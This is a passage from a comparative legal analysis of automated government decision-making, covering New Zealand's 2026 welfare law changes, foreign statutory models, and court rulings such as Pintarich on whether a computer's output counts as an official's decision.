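MSD's plan involved more than the broad authorising provision. According to the explanatory note to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, discretionary powers in the existing Act hindered some further automation. MSD had been using such powers to start reviews automatically, and to suspend and cancel the benefits of people who did not respond. For several kinds of review, Parliament has now replaced the discretion with a duty.

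Under the new section 310A, MSD must review certain benefits, in most cases at least once every 52 weeks. It gives the client at least 20 working days' notice of the information it needs. If the client misses the deadline, MSD "must suspend" the benefit under section 310L, and in some cases most of the client's other benefits. If the client still does not respond, MSD must cancel the payments, usually after eight weeks.

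In Report 46, Australia's Administrative Review Council favoured leaving discretionary decisions to people. New Zealand has instead changed the law so that these decisions require much less judgement, and a rules-based system can apply the new rules without fettering anyone's discretion.

The hospital patient from the earlier example may be worse off as a result. Regulations can excuse groups of people from a review, and MSD's 2025 proposal mentioned those who spend more than 13 weeks in hospital. Someone with a shorter stay would generally have to contact MSD before the deadline to ask for an extension or exemption. If the patient is too ill to do so and no exception applies, MSD must suspend the benefit. An official would have no more discretion than the computer, so the patient could not complain of fettering either.

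The Act leaves some room for judgement. For example, if a client has declared no change in income for three years, the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) "must consider" asking for more information before it continues certain benefits. MSD's *Departmental Disclosure Statement Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) explains that staff, not an automated system, will do this. But the Act imposes the duty on MSD, and section 363A allows a system to comply with MSD's obligations. The Act may therefore not require a person to consider these cases, even though MSD has decided that one will.

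### The passage of the Act and the arguments about it

Parliament passed the bill on 29 May 2026 under urgency, a procedure that speeds up debate. Crimp reported in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that the bill therefore skipped the select committee stage, where members of Parliament examine a bill and hear from the public.

Officials had already raised concerns. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger rules on consultation and on the contents of the standard, but MSD's disclosure statement records that the office "remains concerned" about the general authorising provision. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, which advises departments on the design of bills, met MSD in October 2025 and advised it on the bill's complexity, the criteria for exemptions, which powers should rest with the chief executive and which with Parliament, and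 the risks of such a broad provision. MSD says it strengthened oversight in response while keeping its flexibility.

The Ministry of Social Development's April 2026 *Addendum to Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* received only a "partially meets" rating from the ministry's own quality assurance panel, because consultation had been limited. The addendum attributes this to time constraints and adds that most of the extra proposals "largely codify operational practice". That partly excuses the limited consultation, but the practice included stopping people's income automatically, and the public had never had much chance to comment on it.

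MSD had not consulted Māori specifically either, although they are overrepresented among its clients. The 2025 impact statement said that treating all clients alike might not satisfy the principles of active protection and equity under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. The 2026 disclosure statement repeats most of that passage but leaves out this point.

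The government expects the wider package, which includes a 2025 Act on benefit reviews, to save NZ$158 million over five years after operating costs. The yearly figures in the Ministry of Social Development's *Updating automated decision making use in MSD processes* rise from about $21 million in 2026/27 to $84 million in 2028/29. Only about $20.5 million comes from the 2026 Act, all of it from a change in how MSD treats children who turn 18. If the caregiver did not reply to its letter, MSD used to assume the child was still dependent until the end of the year. It will now remove the child from the caregiver's benefit unless the caregiver shows that the child is still studying and is not financially independent. The saving seems to come mostly from reversing that assumption, and a human official applying the new rule would save about as much in benefits.

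Ministers argued mainly that the bill would make the welfare system more efficient. In the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the social development minister, Louise Upston, said that the bill did not affect who was eligible for help. *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions*, from 1News, reports that she also expected fewer delays, fewer errors and less unnecessary debt. Scott Simpson, who introduced the bill, told Parliament that MSD would automate "simple, rules based decisions" and keep human judgement where it was needed. The efficiency argument has some weight, because MSD processed over 400,000 medical certificates for Jobseeker Support alone in the year to July 2024, and people would wait longer for their money if staff had to handle every routine step.

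Opposition members objected to the process and the breadth of the power. Labour's Helen White complained that the government had blacked out the part of the impact statement that explained the problem. Officials withheld much of that part from the published copy as privileged legal advice, so the public cannot see how serious they thought the legal risk was. The Greens' Ricardo Menéndez March called the bill a "carte blanche expansion" and cited Australia's experience with Robodebt. Oriini Kaipara of Te Pāti Māori, the Māori Party, doubted the promised safeguards because of the ministry's past treatment of Māori and disabled people.

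Outside Parliament, CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* called for consultation with disabled people before any change to welfare law that affects them. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law* reported that critics thought the Act should have stated what MSD may and may not automate.

The text supports the critics on that last point. Section 363A covers "any decision" under a specified provision and does not exclude discretionary ones, although Simpson's description of simple, rules-based decisions may well accurately describe MSD's plans. The main limits are in the standard, which MSD writes.

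### The Automated Decision-Making Standard

The current standard, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) of 7 May, applies to proposals to automate a decision that could affect someone's support or the obligations attached to it. It treats a decision as automated if no person is substantially involved in making it.

Each automated process has a "Business Owner", the person accountable for it at any given time. Unlike section 363A(7), this identifies a real person inside the ministry. But the Business Owner is accountable for the process and need not be the person whom the law treats as having made the decision. MSD must also tell each affected client who is accountable for the decision. The standard does not specify whether that should be the Business Owner, the chief executive or somebody else, or what should happen to an accountable person whose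 system goes wrong.

Much of the Business Owner's role is accepting risk. Before MSD automates a discretionary decision, it must identify any legal risks. Each risk must then be mitigated or removed, or the Business Owner must accept it. The standard also requires automated decisions to be lawful, so accepting a risk is presumably meant for cases where the law is uncertain. The Business Owner's acceptance cannot make an unlawful decision lawful, and if a court later found that a system had fettered a discretion, clients would already have borne the consequences.

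If monitoring finds a problem, MSD must correct it as soon as practicable or bring people back into the process. Until the correction is ready, the system can apparently keep running, with the Business Owner "accepting all risks involved". The chief executive may also approve exceptions to the standard. Section 363A requires every approved use to be consistent with the standard, but MSD could argue that an exception is consistent because the standard itself allows exceptions.

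The rules on appeals are stronger than in the 2023 version, which required only that the review of a challenged decision not be automated. The new version requires human decision-makers with the power to correct the decision and to look beyond the automated part of the process. In the case of the misfiled form, the system correctly applied its rule to a faulty record, so a reviewer could find the error only by looking beyond the system's reasoning to the rest of the case.

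The section on "human oversight" covers only this process for challenging decisions. Nobody has to review a suspension before it takes effect, so clients are protected only if they notice an error and complain. MSD may also struggle to learn from complaints. When someone asked in 2025 how many it had received about automated decisions, MSD replied that it did not sort complaints by topic and would have to read them all to find out.

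### MSD's position on generative AI

*Automated decision-making*, a page from MSD's benefits service, Work and Income, says "We do not use generative AI in our automated decision-making processes", which is a commitment about current practice. Generative AI is the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Another version of the page instead says "Automated decision-making is not generative AI", which reads more like a definition. As a definition it is wrong, since a department could use a generative model to make a decision with no human involved.

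The Ministry of Social Development (MSD)'s *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard* gives some fairly simple examples, including renewing Jobseeker Support when a client meets all the criteria and checking whether student loan applicants already receive a benefit. Another example is identifying young people to invite into a support service. This may involve more prediction, but the page does not describe the method. In its 2024 briefing, MSD described its automated decision-making as technically a form of AI, though not a generative one.

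RNZ's *Ministry of Social Development to use basic AI to regrant benefits* (2025) reported opponents' fears that an earlier amendment would allow AI to cut benefits and impose sanctions. The ministry (MSD) replied that it did not plan to use generative AI or automated decisions in that way. But in its impact statement two months earlier, MSD had said it already suspended and cancelled benefits automatically when clients did not complete a review. The two statements may be consistent if MSD's reply covered only sanctions for breaching obligations such as looking for work, though that distinction might matter little to someone whose payments had stopped.

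Neither section 363A nor the standard rules out generative AI. The 2023 standard covered algorithms that use patterns from "machine learning or Artificial Intelligence". The 2026 version mentions only machine learning, but this probably does not exclude generative models, since they are produced by machine learning. A generative system would have to meet the approval conditions, including reasonable reliability, and MSD would have to put any complex algorithm through its internal development process. MSD's promise not to use generative AI appears on a website and not in the standard, so MSD could withdraw it without consulting the Privacy Commissioner or the Human Rights Commission.

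## How other countries authorise automated official decisions

Australia and New Zealand treat a program's output as an official's decision largely because their statutes give most powers to officials. Other countries have dealt with automation differently, and some had less of a problem to begin with. The United Kingdom lets a computer make benefit decisions as long as somebody is responsible for operating it. Germany and Finland restrict the kinds of decision that a computer may make, while Sweden generally permits automated decisions with almost no conditions. Canadian immigration law treats the system as a tool that a minister or officer uses, and French law mainly requires that people be told an algorithm was involved.

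### The United Kingdom: responsibility for the computer

Section 2 of the United Kingdom's *Social Security Act 1998* is three years older than the first of the Australian provisions. It covers decisions, determinations, assessments and certificates that the Secretary of State has to make or issue under social security, child support and war pensions legislation. Either an officer acting under the Secretary of State's authority or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" may make or issue them.

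The Carltona principle already let an officer decide on a minister's behalf, and section 2 gives the computer a similar position by statute. If a computer suspended the benefit over the misfiled form, the decision would be the Secretary of State's. There would be no need to pretend that an officer had made it, because the officer is responsible only for the computer's operation.

A decision's author answers for its content, including whether the evidence supports it and whether it takes account of the recipient's circumstances. A person responsible only for the machine's operation answers for matters such as whether it runs as intended and who may change it, and could do that job well without ever having heard of the recipient. Under Australia's section 6A, by contrast, the Secretary counts as the decision's author.

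The British wording is more open about the computer's role, but the Act does not define responsibility for the computer's operation. Section 2 does not require the department to name the officer, test the computer or publish anything about it. An article in Counsel, the magazine of the Bar of England and Wales, suggests that fully automated processes with limited human oversight may indicate a lack of the responsibility that the statute requires. That goes rather far if it means that somebody must oversee each case, since section 2 plainly allows the computer to decide. The argument would be stronger if no officer could explain what the system was doing or stop it, as might happen with a model that an outside supplier updates.

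If a contractor may make a decision for the Secretary of State, so may a computer whose operation the contractor is responsible for. A private firm could then be responsible for the computer, but the decision would still be the Secretary of State's.

Parliament has kept extending the list of legislation in section 2, which now includes Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Personal Independence Payment requires judgements about how far a health condition limits someone's daily life, but section 2 has no exception for discretion or judgement. It also covers "determinations", which are often steps towards a decision. This makes it easier to argue that a computer may settle whether a legal condition is met, which Australia's section 495A leaves unclear.

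It is hard to tell how often the Department for Work and Pensions relies on section 2. In March 2025 a minister told Parliament that the department had deployed 58 automations, 38 of them active, and that they had handled 44.46 million claims. Counsel's article notes that "automation" may refer to any technology that replaces human work, so the figure probably includes much that is not a decision. The department also has a machine-learning tool that scores the fraud risk of requests for advance payments, but it passes suspicious requests to staff.

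Section 2 has no correction rule of its own because the Act's ordinary rules apply. The Secretary of State can revise a decision, and the revision normally takes effect from the date of the original. A claimant can also appeal to a tribunal, usually after asking the department to reconsider. These rules would give the recipient whose form was misfiled a fairly clear way to recover the missed payments, which many of the Australian provisions do not provide. Parliament used different wording for tax in section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which allows the tax authority to do by computer what its officers may do.

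### The 2025 safeguards

British data protection law adds duties that apply whatever the legal source of the power. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Articles 22A to 22D into the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. These articles have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

The main safeguards apply to a "significant decision", meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, if it uses personal data and there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The suspension of a benefit would qualify. Under Article 22C, the controller, which is the body that determines how and why to use the data, must have measures that:

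- give the person information about the decision
- let the person make representations
- let the person obtain human intervention
- let the person contest the decision

These measures can all come after the decision, so the recipient could lose a payment before anyone looked at the form. Article 22C also does not specify what the human who intervenes must be able to do. Sales suggested, when discussing the rule against fettering, that meaningful oversight requires an official who has considered all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the result. A similar test would make sense in Article 22C.

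Article 22D gives the Secretary of State an unusual power to make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, providing that certain cases are, or are not, "to be taken to be" cases of meaningful human involvement. The Australian fiction concerns who made the decision, whereas this one would concern whether a person took part in it. If regulations treated a cursory check as meaningful, the safeguards in Article 22C would no longer apply to decisions checked in that way.

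The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health data. Under Article 22B, a solely automated decision that uses such information needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with one of two other grounds. One of these grounds is that the law requires or authorises the decision. Section 2 of the 1998 Act probably counts as such a law, but the department must still show a substantial public interest.

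Police and other law enforcement bodies can postpone the safeguards, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is weaker still, because their process is not "entirely automated" if it gives a human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision, which suggests that nobody has to use it.

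Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the reform as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive approach that relies on safeguards. The reform does not apply to decisions made before February 2026. Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that it removes people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data is involved. For benefits, the loss may be smaller than this objection implies, because the old prohibition already exempted decisions authorised by law. But the Act also repealed the older safeguards for those decisions, which gave people a month to ask for reconsideration or for a new decision with human involvement. Article 22C sets no comparable timetable.

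None of these safeguards gives an official the power to automate a decision. A council could comply with all of them and still act unlawfully if the relevant statute required one of its officers to decide.

### Germany and Austria: limits on the kind of decision

German law generally gives powers to an authority, such as a tax office or benefits agency. A decision belongs to the authority no matter who prepared it, so there is less need for a rule that attributes a computer's output to a named official. The legislature has concentrated on which decisions an authority may leave to a computer.

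Germany's general rule has been in section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act since 2017. It concerns administrative acts, which are binding rulings in individual cases, such as the grant of a permit. According to lexmea's online copy of the Act, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if legislation permits it and there is neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

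Section 35a excludes decisions that involve discretion (*Ermessen*) or a margin of judgement (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). An authority has discretion if the conditions for acting are met and it can still choose what to do. It has a margin of judgement if the law leaves it to assess whether a condition is met and the courts only partly review that assessment, as with the marking of an examination. A vague term does not create such a margin if the courts fully review how an authority applies it. Section 35a does not prevent a computer from applying a term of that kind, although writing a program to do so might be difficult.

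In the original benefits example, section 35a would rule out full automation because the official "may" suspend the payment and so has discretion. Under New Zealand's new duty to suspend, section 35a would allow full automation, provided that other legislation permitted it. The German condition may therefore encourage a legislature to remove discretion first, as New Zealand did.

The rules on broadcasting fees give the permission that section 35a requires. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows the regional public broadcasters to issue fee notices fully automatically, again only where there is no discretion or margin of judgement.

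Tax and social security have their own, broader rules. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, tax authorities may assess tax entirely by computer unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can supply such a reason by filling in a field of the tax return meant for matters they think an official should look at. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code uses a similar test for social security. Neither provision requires further legislation for each type of decision, and neither mentions discretion. A discretionary power is arguably always a reason for an official to handle the case, but the legislature did not include that in either provision.

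German law also addresses facts that the program's designers did not expect. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, required authorities that issue automated acts to consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automatic process would not find. The federal Act and the Social Code impose the same duty. If the hospital patient had written to explain the delay, the agency could not lawfully have ignored the letter just because its program had no field for it. However, the general Act relaxes some procedural duties for automated acts, including the duties to hear the person first and to give reasons.

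The ordinary rules for correcting decisions apply to automated ones. A person can generally lodge an objection or go to court. In social security, an agency that wrongly withheld a benefit must normally withdraw the unlawful decision, even after the appeal deadline has passed, and pay up to four years of arrears. The Australian and New Zealand provisions on substituted decisions, by contrast, allow officials to replace a decision but do not require them to.

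The German parliament amended the Administrative Procedure Act in 2026 but left section 35a unchanged. The changes, set out in the Deutscher Bundestag's committee report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), mainly concern electronic communication. They also revise the rules on deemed approvals, under which an application counts as approved if the authority fails to decide in time, by default within three months. German law uses a legal fiction here because the authority has made no decision, but it does not require one for decisions made by a computer. The Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), a progress report on administrative reform, describes plans to make deemed approvals the rule instead of the exception.

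The German government has proposed a separate bill for some decisions that require more judgement. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) went to the upper house in August. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026), AI would help process asylum applications, but a human would still make the final decision.

Austria has started from a stricter position. According to notes on a draft law, published by the Austrian Parliament in March 2026, the general procedure Act requires a human to approve each decision, so full automation needs a new legal basis. A June version from the Parliament would allow fully automated written decisions in both ordinary administrative procedure and administrative penalty proceedings. Some special laws had already gone further in people's favour, for example by providing family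 allowance to parents who had not applied for it.

### Sweden and Finland: a general permission and a detailed one

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in July 2018, allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. The permission for automation is a single word in the Swedish text. It does not exclude discretionary decisions or learning systems, or require the authority to announce that it is using a computer. As in Germany, the power to decide usually belongs to the authority, so the Act does not treat an automated decision as an official's.

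Delegation remained a problem in Swedish local government. Municipalities act through committees of elected members, and the Local Government Act allowed a committee to delegate decisions only to people. Parliament had to amend the Act in 2022 before committees could generally automate decisions. A broad permission to automate may therefore have little effect if another statute specifies who must exercise the power.

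Swedish law relies on general protections for anyone affected. An authority must normally give reasons for a decision that significantly affects someone. It must also change a decision that is clearly wrong in an important respect, if it can do so quickly and simply without harming any party. People can appeal to an administrative court. These rules would help the recipient of the suspended benefit only after somebody noticed the mistake.

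Finland legislated in much more detail. Its parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had been concerned that automation might weaken the constitutional rule that officials are personally answerable for the lawfulness of what they do. The resulting amendments to two Acts have been in force since May 2023. The Administrative Procedure Act governs which matters an authority may decide automatically, and the Act on Information Management in Public Administration governs how it must run the system.

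An authority may automate a matter only if no part of it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The system must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance. In the benefits example, an official would have to assess whether the recipient had a good excuse, but the program could then calculate the payment and issue the decision. Because people must write the rules, an authority cannot decide cases with a machine-learning model that derives its own criteria, though it might use such a model for other tasks.

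Before using an automated system, the authority must document it, check its quality and make a formal decision to deploy it, which it must publish. It must also monitor the system for errors. The public and supervisory bodies can examine the deployment decision, which links the system to people who can answer for putting it into use. This resembles the British idea of responsibility for operation, but adds actual duties.

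In Finland, an individual must be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to correct an automated decision, unless the decision gave them what they had asked for. A human must decide that request, whereas the British safeguards provide only for "human intervention".

### Canada: the system as a tool

Part 4.1 of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Protection Act deals with electronic administration and dates from 2015. Section 186.1(5) allows the minister to use an electronic system, "including an automated system", to make a decision or determination under the Act. If the minister has made the system available, an officer may also use it to make a decision or determination, or to examine a person.

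Under the Canadian subsection, the minister or officer makes the decision by using the system. This works much like the Australian provisions, because the decision is legally a person's even if nobody considered the case. But Canadian law does not expressly deem the system's decision to be the officer's. The subsection begins "for greater certainty", a phrase Canadian drafters use when they think the law already permits something and want to remove doubt. This wording is less clear than a deeming provision about whether an officer who merely switched the system on has "used" it to make each of the decisions that follow.

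The subsection does not exclude discretionary decisions or learning systems, and it has no rule on substituted decisions. An applicant must generally rely on the Act's ordinary appeals, where they exist, or ask the Federal Court for permission to seek judicial review. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets stronger limits. It requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact and to have a human make the final decision where the impact is high. The directive is government policy, so the government can change it without Parliament's approval.

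### France: a duty to disclose

Since the Digital Republic Act of 2016, article L. 311-3-1 of France's code on relations between the public and the administration has required authorities to disclose in an individual decision when it is based on algorithmic processing. The person can then ask for the rules that define the processing and the main features of how the authority applied them.

Under an implementing decree, the authority must explain in an intelligible form how far the processing contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and their weighting in the person's case, and the operations the system carried out. The recipient of the misfiled form could learn from this explanation that the system had searched only one file. Larger administrations must also publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for individual decisions.

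The duty to disclose applies whether or not an official took part in the decision, so it covers systems that only recommend a result. Australian deeming provisions, by contrast, usually don't cover programs that only advise. Exceptions for protected secrets can limit what the authority has to disclose.

Article 47 of the Data Protection Act adds further conditions for fully automated decisions. The system may not use sensitive data, and the decision is void if it lacks the required statement. The body in charge must keep enough control over the processing and its development to explain in detail how the processing worked in the person's case. The Constitutional Council has held that this rules out algorithms that revise their own rules without the administration's control and validation. An authority also may not decide an administrative appeal by automated processing alone.

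Voiding the decision is a much stronger sanction than any for failing to publish in Australia or New Zealand, where the decision generally still stands. But the threat of voiding enforces only the requirement to state that an algorithm was used, and doesn't ensure that the decision is correct.

### Comparing the designs

A legislature can attribute an automated decision to an official, make someone responsible for operating the system, exclude discretionary decisions from automation, or combine these rules. Finland assigns responsibility for operation and excludes discretion, while Australia's section 6A does little more than attribute the decision. Attribution is most useful where the law gives a power to a named official, and adding it to German or Swedish law would probably change little.

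For Sweden, Finland, Canada and France, the table gives the provisions as the legislatures adopted them and does not track later amendments.

| | Who is treated as deciding | May a system exercise discretion? | Are learning systems allowed? | What correction is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Australia and New Zealand** | The responsible official, or in New Zealand an unnamed authorised person | Usually not excluded | Not excluded | Often an optional substituted decision, plus ordinary review |
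| **United Kingdom, benefits** | The computer makes the Secretary of State's decision | Not excluded | Not excluded | Revision, appeal, and human intervention on request |
| **Germany, general rule** | The authority | No, and no margin of judgement either | Not expressly excluded | Objection or court action |
| **Germany, tax and social security** | The authority | Not expressly excluded, but an official must handle cases that call for it | Not expressly excluded | Objection or court action, with a duty to correct many benefit errors |
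| **Sweden** | The authority | Not excluded | Not excluded | A duty to change clearly wrong decisions in some cases, and appeal |
| **Finland** | The authority | Only if an official has assessed the parts that need judgement | Not for making the decision | A free request for correction, which a human decides |
| **Canada, immigration** | The minister or officer who uses the system | Not excluded by the Act | Not excluded by the Act | Ordinary appeals or judicial review |
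| **France** | The authority | Not expressly excluded | Not if they revise their own rules without the administration's control | An administrative appeal that a human must decide, and court action |

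## Court rulings on whether a computer's output is an official's decision

A deeming provision is necessary only if a computer's output would not otherwise count as an official's decision. Courts in Australia, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have reached different answers to that question in disputes over a tax debt, late-filing penalties and a criminal record. No deeming provision applied in most of these cases, so they mainly show the legal position of people and agencies without one.

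### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned Joseph Pintarich, who had not filed four years of tax returns on time. In November 2014 he owed about A$821,000 in tax and about A$335,000 in interest. Section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act 1953 lets the Commissioner of Taxation cancel this interest in certain cases, including when the Commissioner is satisfied that special circumstances make it fair and reasonable. Pintarich's accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest.

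The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who could exercise the power in the Deputy Commissioner's name. He and Pintarich spoke in early December. According to Celantano's note, the tax office wanted the tax paid in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing to show his bank.

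Celantano entered some information into a computer template, and on 8 December the system produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Celantano had not read the letter and could not later explain how the sentence about interest got there.

Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him the money, and he paid on time. In May 2015 the tax office refused to cancel most of the interest and demanded another A$344,604.90. It later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of the interest.

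Pintarich argued that the Deputy Commissioner had already cancelled the interest in December 2014 and had no power to decide the matter again. Both sides accepted that the 2016 decision would be invalid if there had been an earlier one. The trial judge found no earlier decision and read the letter as covering only the tax plus the interest that would build up before the payment date. On appeal, all three judges preferred Pintarich's reading that the lump sum would settle the whole debt.

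Justices Moshinsky and Derrington dismissed his appeal anyway. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing that conclusion. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much, because an internal policy limited officers of his rank to A$75,000.

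The majority took these two requirements from *Semunigus*, a case about whether a refugee tribunal had finished with a matter before it received a late submission. The tribunal member had clearly made up his mind, and the dispute was about whether he had done enough to make his decision final. *Semunigus* is therefore fairly weak support for requiring a mental process in every case. The majority accepted that their general description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. They also accepted that the outcome might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but thought such a mix-up "unlikely to arise very often".

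Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had authority to cancel the interest, was dealing with Pintarich's request, and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter and signs a mistyped version without checking it. Kerr also pointed out that a court order is still a decision if it fails to express what the judge intended, although the court may be able to correct it.

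Kerr also doubted such cases would remain rare. Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

Each side might have done better with a different argument. The tax office could have accepted that Celantano made a decision but argued that a legal error left it without effect. Its lawyers chose not to, and Kerr thought the court could not decide the case on a ground they had given up. During the appeal, Pintarich asked to rely on contract or on estoppel, a rule that can hold people to statements that others have relied on. The judges refused because the tax office would have called different evidence if he had raised these points at the trial. The case therefore doesn't establish that someone in his position has no remedy.

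The High Court refused Pintarich leave to appeal on 17 October 2018. According to the law firm Sladen's *Pintarich* (2018), the court considered that the appeal had insufficient prospects of success. The refusal does not make the majority's reasoning a ruling of the High Court.

### The tax office's response

A senator later asked the Commissioner of Taxation, Chris Jordan, whether the office should admit and correct its mistakes instead of leaving the other person to bear the consequences. Accountants Daily reported that Jordan "absolutely agreed".

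The office then rewrote the template. Lian, in *‘Fulsome survey of facts and evidence’ required*, reported the office's explanation that the system had not let Celantano view or change the letter before it went out. Staff had used the same template 82,217 times in the year to October 2018. This casts some doubt on the majority's confidence that such cases would be rare, especially if officers could not check any of the letters, although the figure doesn't show how many contained mistakes.

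The tax office also argued that people should read its letters in light of all the facts. Sladen's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* objects that this leaves taxpayers to work out whether an apparently clear letter records a decision. The office had some basis for its position, because before Pintarich paid, it had issued three statements that still showed the interest. But the outcome depended on what Celantano had or had not concluded, which Pintarich could not have known.

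According to the office, the case set no wider principle for automated systems, because an officer was responsible for the decision and no "intelligent" system was involved. That describes the facts fairly, but the majority relied on a general account of what a decision is. A benefit suspension that no official knew about would fit that account even less well than Pintarich's letter did.

### Would a deeming provision have changed the result?

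No deeming provision applied to the letter. Kerr mentioned section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a program's decisions as the agency's, but only as an example of how the law was changing.

Even if the tax legislation had contained a provision like section 6A, Pintarich would still have needed to show that a computer program had made a decision about his interest. The program had put standard sentences and a figure into a letter, and nothing suggests that anyone had set it up to assess requests to cancel interest. Section 6A does not treat everything a computer prints as a decision, and the government has said that the similar child support provisions do not cover programs that merely assist an official. Celantano was handling the case himself and used the template to write up what he thought he had agreed.

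Section 101B of the National Health Act is broader, since it covers any "administrative action", but even a deeming provision that broad probably would not have helped Pintarich. It might have made sending the letter the Commissioner's own act, but nobody disputed that the tax office had sent it. Pintarich lost because nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, and attributing the letter to a more senior person would not have changed that.

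The result could well have been different if the tax office had let a program decide the requests. If the program had approved Pintarich's request by mistake, the approval would have been the Commissioner's decision under a provision like section 6A, even though no official had thought about it. A court could hardly require a human mental process in such a case, because that requirement would leave the provision with almost nothing to apply to.

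Section 8AAG requires the Commissioner to be "satisfied", and the tax office might still argue that the Commissioner had not been satisfied of anything. The majority mentioned Celantano's lack of satisfaction as a possible further reason for finding no decision. Even if that argument failed, Pintarich might not have kept the benefit of the mistake, because an official could replace the approval under a correction rule like section 101B's. The narrower rule for visas in section 495B would not allow this. For someone who has borrowed money because of a computer's decision, the correction rule may matter as much as the deeming provision.

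### British tax penalties and the missing officer

British tax law gave several powers to "an officer", but HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, used computers to issue many of its notices. *Company tax return late filing penalty must be issued by an individual* (2017), by the accounting firm Mazars, notes that in the 2016 case *Donaldson* the Court of Appeal expressed "considerable doubts" about whether a computer programmed to carry out a general penalty policy could give valid notice. The court did not have to decide the point.

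The First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, decided a similar case in *Khan Properties* (2017). A company's tax return was more than six weeks late. Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017) reports that the penalty notice came from HMRC's corporation tax service and named no officer, although it used the word "I". The company argued that it had relied on an accountant whom HMRC had delayed by suddenly withdrawing some software. The judge also considered whether the penalty was valid.

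Section 100(1) of the Taxes Management Act 1970 allowed an authorised officer to impose a penalty of whatever amount "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". According to the tax website Ross Martin, the tribunal held that this required "a flesh and blood human being", so a computer could not impose the penalty. No provision applied that would have treated the computer's decision as an officer's. The ruling is easy to understand because the section requires an opinion, and a program that adds a fixed sum to late accounts does not form one.

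In *Expion Silverstone* (2018, available on BAILII), another tribunal said of the authorised officer, "It is not a computer. Nor is it HMRC." On that view, HMRC could not make a penalty valid by attributing it to the department as a whole. It had to be attributable to an individual officer, however junior.

A related problem arose with income tax returns, where people are liable for a late-filing penalty only if an officer has first given them notice to file. A First-tier Tribunal judge allowed two taxpayers' appeals because HMRC's paperwork did not show that an officer had issued the notices. The judge did so before considering whether the taxpayers had a reasonable excuse, according to Tax Adviser's *An officer and an automaton*.

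HMRC won both appeals in *HMRC v Rogers and Shaw* (2019). The Upper Tribunal held that the lower tribunal's judge had acted unfairly by raising the issue without inviting submissions on it, and that the notice did not have to identify an officer. But it also held that an officer must have authorised the notice, and that HMRC had to prove this. The evidence HMRC needed would depend partly on what the taxpayer disputed.

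This approach seems workable for automated notices, because an officer could approve the criteria for a large batch without anyone having to consider each taxpayer. HMRC would, however, need records showing that an officer had approved the criteria.

### Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020

On 31 October 2019, before the Upper Tribunal heard *Rogers and Shaw*, the government announced a law to put HMRC's use of automation "beyond doubt". Section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020* allows HMRC to do anything that an officer may do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". Anything HMRC does in this way has the same effect as if an officer had done it or, if the law calls for a particular kind of officer, as if that kind of officer had done it.

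The section's examples include determining a penalty under section 100, the provision at issue in *Khan Properties*. HMRC may therefore use a computer even where the older legislation refers to an officer's opinion.

Section 103 works much like a deeming provision, but it lets the department act as a body. Unlike Australia's section 6A, it does not identify a responsible official.

Parliament also provided that the section "is treated as always having been in force". But taxpayers kept the benefit of any court or tribunal ruling made before 11 March 2020 that an act was ineffective because no officer had done it, unless the ruling had been overturned by that date. HMRC had originally proposed to protect only those with a settled judgment before the October announcement.

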